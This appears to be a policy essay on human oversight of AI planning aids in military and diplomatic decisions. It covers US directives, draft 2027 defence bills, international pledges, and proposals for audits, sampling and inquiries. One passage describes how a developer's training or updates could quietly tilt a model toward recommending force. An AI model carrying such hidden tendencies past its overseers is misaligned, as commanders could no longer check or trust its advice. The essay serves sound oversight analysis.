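Hardly any rules require someone to check a whole plan that AI helped to write. Most of the rules armed forces have adopted for AI concern weapons, so they don't apply to software that summarises reports or ranks river crossings.

### Directive 3000.09 and planning software

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews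 for urgent military need. An officer can exercise human judgment without manual control, for example by studying the area, deciding to launch the weapon and then leaving it to operate by itself.

A drone that picks its own targets goes through two rounds of review, while a language model that proposes a thousand targets for people to approve goes through neither. Congress also learns more about the drone, because a staff can start using a new planning tool without triggering any of the Pentagon's duties to report on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it waives the directive, give its reasons in an unclassified notice, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. According to Lawfare, the newest of these duties also lets Congress see more of the department's legal analysis.

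The defence act for 2026 covers some planning software. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, which plainly includes Maven. The January 2028 deadline falls 22 months after the Minab strike, however, and a specialist tool with 200 users would not count as major. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may be open to only a few people. Assessing a system also cannot establish whether anyone checked its work on a given day.

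### The 2027 defence bill

Congress uses the defence authorisation act, which it passes almost every year, to set rules for the Pentagon. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have closed much of the gap. Section 1513 would have given the Pentagon a year to update its policies on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including systems for operational planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He argued that ordinary planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its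 answer.

"Materially influence" is close to the first condition for a joint decision, that another permitted output would have changed the decision in some respect that matters. However, the draft covered systems by their intended purpose. An officer who asks a general office chatbot to tidy up the commander's guidance may get back a sentence that puts speed first. That sentence could shape the plan more than any targeting software, but the draft would not have covered the chatbot because nobody intended it for planning.

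The draft listed what the new policies had to include, such as testing, training, override mechanisms, and "auditability, traceability, and accountability". The list did not require anyone to re-examine the AI's part before approval, which would have left the Pentagon to decide whether to add that duty. The same package contained an item headed "Accelerating Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Joint Planning and Decision Advantage", so the members wanted more AI planning as well as more rules for it.

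The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Most of these requirements suit machines in operation, such as a drone whose operator can take back control. Staff have no equivalent control over an intelligence summary once they have built a plan on it, so the records are the useful part for joint decisions.

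Much of this wording came from bills by individual senators. The committee largely followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Mark Kelly's proposal began as the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), and he succeeded in adding it to the committee's bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The proposal covers AI capabilities as well as weapons, but it defines the use of force as kinetic force against a target, so an AI-written plan that led to eight soldiers drowning at a ford would not count as a use of force.

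Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, comes closer to addressing joint decisions. It refers to AI that generates, ranks or recommends "targets or courses of action", and has a clause on accountable individuals for each system. But the bill applies to weapon systems that use AI in this way, so lawyers could argue about whether a language model that only drafts plans is part of one.

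The committee's draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. The history of the American war plan suggests that this omission matters, because a president who ordered a launch would largely have been ordering strikes on targets the planners had chosen.

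The main criticism of these proposals is that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI. Witnesses made this point at a congressional hearing on September 16, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to use the bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

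*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft. Both chambers released new texts on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that some differences were unresolved. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps the subcommittee's plan for a directory of test sites and includes a pilot programme on securing data for AI systems. Neither provision would change how a commander checks a plan. None of the committees' language on planning aids or human responsibility was law at that point, so it is evidence of what members wanted but not of what the Pentagon will have to do.

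### What governments have promised each other

Governments have made several statements about human control of military AI. Nearly all are political promises that no court could enforce, and they require little of the person who approves a joint decision.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", and without a text it is unclear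 what either side thinks it promised.

In February 2026, 85 governments attended the summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its principles, which affirm human responsibility and call for clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse them.

The longest-running United Nations talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons, so they don't cover planning aids. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 covers military AI more broadly and affirms that international law applies at every stage of a system's life. That law includes the duty to verify targets, which the resolution does not extend. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI call for clear human responsibility and for AI that people can understand and trace.

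| Commitment | Decisions it covers | What it asks of people | Could a commander comply by approving without checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Keep control of the decision | Probably |
| Trump–Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Military decisions made with AI | Be involved | Yes |
| A Coruña principles, 2026 | Military uses of AI | Keep responsibility, test systems and train users | Yes, if the army has done the testing and training |
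| UN resolution, 2024 | Military uses of AI | Follow existing law | Not where the law requires verification |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Allies' defence uses of AI | Keep responsibility and make AI traceable | Yes, if someone could have traced the output |

The American nuclear posture review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the estimates and options presented before the decision, which the later Biden–Xi statement does not clearly cover. However, a person who forwards an AI summary without reading it could still claim to be in the loop.

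The American-led 2023 declaration on responsible military AI calls on states to train people who use or approve AI capabilities, so that they can judge those capabilities in context and are less prone to automation bias. It is one of the few international texts to recognise that this bias can predictably lead people to err even when they are present and willing to exercise judgement.

### When approval is all the rule requires

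A rule that requires only that a human decide can be met even when nobody knows why an AI system recommended a course of action. Suppose a system shows a brigade commander a single screen that recommends crossing at a ford, gives two sentences of reasons and offers buttons to approve or reject. The commander reads it in fifteen seconds and approves. The headquarters has complied with the rule, because a human was involved, could have refused and carries ultimate responsibility.

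Lawmakers can require more than this. The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems, but for software that recognises people's faces at a distance, it forbids anyone, with some exceptions, from acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. A comparable rule for joint military decisions would specify which part of the AI's work someone must re-examine and who may do so, and would forbid that person from relying on the AI's own account of its reasons.

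The rule should apply only to whatever would change the choice if it were wrong. A staff that had to re-derive every sentence in a fuel annex would soon sign off on checks without doing them. In the river example, the rule would cover whether the ford can bear heavy vehicles, where the enemy's reserves are, and how much weight the ranking gave to speed.

### Treaties have no equivalent rule

Diplomacy has no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and apparently no rule elsewhere requires a person to re-examine what AI contributed to a negotiating position. The law of treaties covers who has authority to sign, but not how the signatory arrived at the text. Clearance rules require officials to read drafts on behalf of their offices, but are based on the assumption that a person wrote each draft and can answer questions about it. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes courts, asylum and border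 control, but not negotiation.

Oversight of negotiations may be neglected partly because a bad negotiating brief causes no immediate deaths, and partly because a ministry can usually blame a poor bargain on the other side. But a clause on when a state may withdraw can remain in force for fifty years, and a wrong estimate of the other party's limits leaves no physical damage to investigate.

Foreign ministries could fill part of the gap without a new treaty. The clearance sheet could mark any passage that AI drafted and any claim about the other side that rests on an AI estimate. One official could then compare the final text with the delegation's instructions, and no new AI wording would be allowed after that. This would be irritating on the last night of a conference, but that is when people are least likely to notice a "shall" that should be a "should". Congress could put such a rule in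 the State Department authorisation act, which is part of the defence bill's December text.

### A named owner for the whole and for the joins

Oversight could start by making one named officer responsible for the whole plan behind each important joint decision. That officer would have a duty to understand how the parts fit together and the authority to stop the plan. The HALO Act's accountable individuals answer for a system, but they may have left the army by the time a brigade relies on it, so each important decision needs its own accountable officer as well.

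That owner's most important job is to check the handovers, where one person or program passes work to another. At each one, the owner asks what went in, what came out and which caveats were dropped. Before the Chinese embassy was bombed, everyone checked some part of the work, but nobody checked how a street address had been turned into coordinates. Eight contributors working in sequence have only seven handovers, out of 28 possible pairs. If each handover takes ten minutes to inspect, the owner needs 70 minutes, less than 2% of the brigade's three days.

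Experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues on software companies' teams of AI agents offer limited support for giving each joint decision an owner. The most reliable remedy they tested included a designated safety lead with the power to change any part of the work. A human owner, however, risks becoming just someone to blame, a position Elish calls the crumple zone. An officer is in that position if they have the title but only two minutes to review an order and no right to delay it. An army can test whether ownership is real by counting how often owners have stopped or changed a plan and checking what happened to their careers afterwards.

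### Records of what the software rejected

The Senate committee's draft would require records of how a system selected targets. For a joint decision, records of the options the system dropped matter as much. If software generates forty possible crossings and forwards three, the record should list the other thirty-seven, with the rule or score that removed each one and the reports behind that score.

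No commander will read thirty-seven lines, and storing them is useless unless someone reads them. It would be better to brief the commander on the one rejected option that would have won under slightly different priorities. With the weights in the earlier example, the software would recommend the bridge and leave out the ferries. The briefing would add that the ferries come first if the commander moves ten percentage points of weight from speed to safety. That takes ten seconds to say, and it lets the commander, who ought to choose the weights, reconsider them.

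Such records can't include options the software never generated, so staff still need to write down a few ideas of their own first. The records are also worth stealing, because a foreign ministry's list of rejected concessions would show the other side almost exactly how far the ministry might go.

### Repeating a sample of decisions without AI

An army could routinely measure AI's influence on its decisions by choosing a few at random each month and repeating them without AI. Suppose a headquarters makes 400 decisions with AI in a month and a separate team redoes 20 of them from the original evidence. If AI made the outcome worse in one case in ten, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one such case. If AI did so in one case in fifty, the chance would be only 33% in one month, but 91% over six months.

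The team would then have to recognise the bad case, which is harder because two human staffs often disagree too. Random sampling also misses rare disasters. A sensible headquarters would therefore also redo every decision whose failure could kill many people, and do so before the order goes out. It can redo the random samples afterwards, which is too late to help the operations they came from but will show whether reviewers are drifting into agreement with the software.

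A staff that regularly plans without AI can also keep planning when the enemy cuts the network or when the government falls out with the company that supplies the model. This benefit might appeal to commanders more than oversight does.

### Inquiries that don't depend on a malfunction

The House and Senate drafts both provided for recording AI incidents. The Senate committee's version would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Minab probably would not count, because if Maven recommended the site based on a military label in an old database, the software may have worked as designed. Outcomes such as a strike on the wrong building should trigger an inquiry, whether or not anything malfunctioned.

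The inquiry also has to be independent of anyone with an interest in a particular finding. An officer from outside Central Command led the Minab investigation but delivered the findings to Central Command, and the public had still not seen them more than six months later. The US Air Force handles serious aircraft accidents better. It runs one investigation to prevent a repeat, and can promise witnesses confidentiality so that investigators learn what people really did, including which checks they skipped. A separate investigation produces a public report, which informs the families.

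That separation would suit joint decisions well, because few officers will volunteer that they approved forty targets without opening an image if the admission can end their career. But the promise of protection can't extend to covering up a crime, and investigators need the prompts, model version and rejected options before anyone can alter them. If investigators begin with interviews instead, they will mostly collect reasons people thought of after the decision.

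### Letting legislators see secret files

Section 1513 would have given Congress a report every six months until the end of 2032, listing the systems and uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. This would have been a real improvement on the present lack of reporting about planning aids, but the reports would not have shown legislators any individual decisions.

Reports can also become a formality. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April to prepare the department for advanced AI. The committee's report is due in January 2027, but the act gave it no dedicated staff or budget. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public document showed by 30 June whether the Pentagon had met the April deadline. They think persistent questions from even one or a few members of Congress would help, and note that Senator Jim Banks had already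 asked for a briefing.

A stronger form of access would let committee staff with security clearances draw a few decision files at random after an operation ends. The staff would draw the files themselves because the Pentagon would naturally choose well-kept ones. They could then ask the officers in each file why the plan took the form it did, and tell committee members in secret how many could answer. Ten files a year would be a tiny sample, but everyone preparing a file would know it might be drawn.

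Legislators would also need technical help. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that AI systems work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might not have the staff to do this work.

### Delay, secrecy and a fast enemy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in his January 2026 AI strategy that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls could make the military miss opportunities, and that the hard part would be loosening them in time as the tools improve.

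The time needed to check targets is easy to exaggerate. If re-examining a target takes 20 minutes and there are 300 targets a day, 20 reviewers would each work five hours, which is demanding but possible. At 3,000 targets a day they could not keep up, and the commander would have to choose between adding reviewers, reducing the number of targets and leaving some unreviewed. Oversight makes that choice visible. Without it, the army starts leaving targets unreviewed whenever the software gets faster, even though nobody has decided to.

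An enemy's speed is a better objection, but it applies to fewer decisions than its supporters suggest. Nobody can reconstruct the reasoning behind a missile-defence plan while the missile is in the air, so people have to test the system and approve the limits within which it may advise beforehand, and go through the records afterwards. The school at Minab, by contrast, was a fixed building in a war whose starting date the attackers chose. They may have had good reasons to begin that morning, but those reasons would not have justified putting every building with an old file on the first day's list.

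Some delay also has military value. A plan that sends a brigade into a flooded river an hour sooner hasn't gained an hour.

Secrecy limits who can check decisions, but it rarely prevents checking altogether. Cleared officers can take responsibility for plans, repeat decisions and keep records on the same classified network as the original work. Deciding what to publish is harder, because an enemy who learned that reviewers miss 40% of a certain kind of error would try to cause that kind of error. Governments could reasonably withhold such details for some years and still publish how many decisions they sampled, how many changed on review, and how many inquiries remain unfinished, since none of those totals would help an enemy find a target.

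### The developer as an unseen contributor

The methods described so far cover only the headquarters, but the company that developed the model also shapes the plan. The developer's training influences how cautious the model is, which options it refuses to suggest and which considerations it mentions first. Staff can see when the model refuses, but if training has made it slightly more likely to recommend force, they see only a well-argued recommendation. The developer can also change the advice by updating the model, so the version that writes next month's estimate may not be the one that passed the army's tests.

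The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought a developer's influence over its models before the courts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The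 Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped Claude from helping to rank targets that people then approved. The dispute was about machines that act alone and domestic spying, and did not cover this use, which was already shaping a war. The Senate's draft has a similar emphasis. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the draft to the dispute and describes its bans on lethal force without human judgement and on using the technology to monitor or profile people in the United States.

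The government's worry about outside influence is reasonable, and Congress has the same worry about foreign developers. The 2026 act bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government use. But removing Anthropic doesn't remove the influence, because any company that replaces it will have trained a model with its own tendencies. Even a supplier that accepts every lawful use has decided how its model weighs civilian deaths against speed. On the nuclear benchmark, models differed greatly in this way, though their makers had probably never thought about Minab or Moscow.

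The developer can't act as the missing reviewer either, because its staff usually can't see classified prompts and can't tell a brigade whether the ford will stay passable.

Armies can learn the tendencies of each model version from experience, as commanders do with their officers. The House subcommittee's draft would have helped by creating a registry of versions for the Pentagon's shared AI platforms. In June the president also directed the Pentagon, by memorandum, to speed up its adoption of advanced models from several suppliers, which would make comparisons easier. Before switching models, a staff could give the old and new ones the same 50 past planning problems, five times each, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. If two runs of the old model recommend different plans 10% of the time, and the old and new models differ 30% of the time, the switch has changed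 the advice. Officers would then need to read the plans that changed to find out whether the new model tends to recommend the ford in particular or attacking in general.
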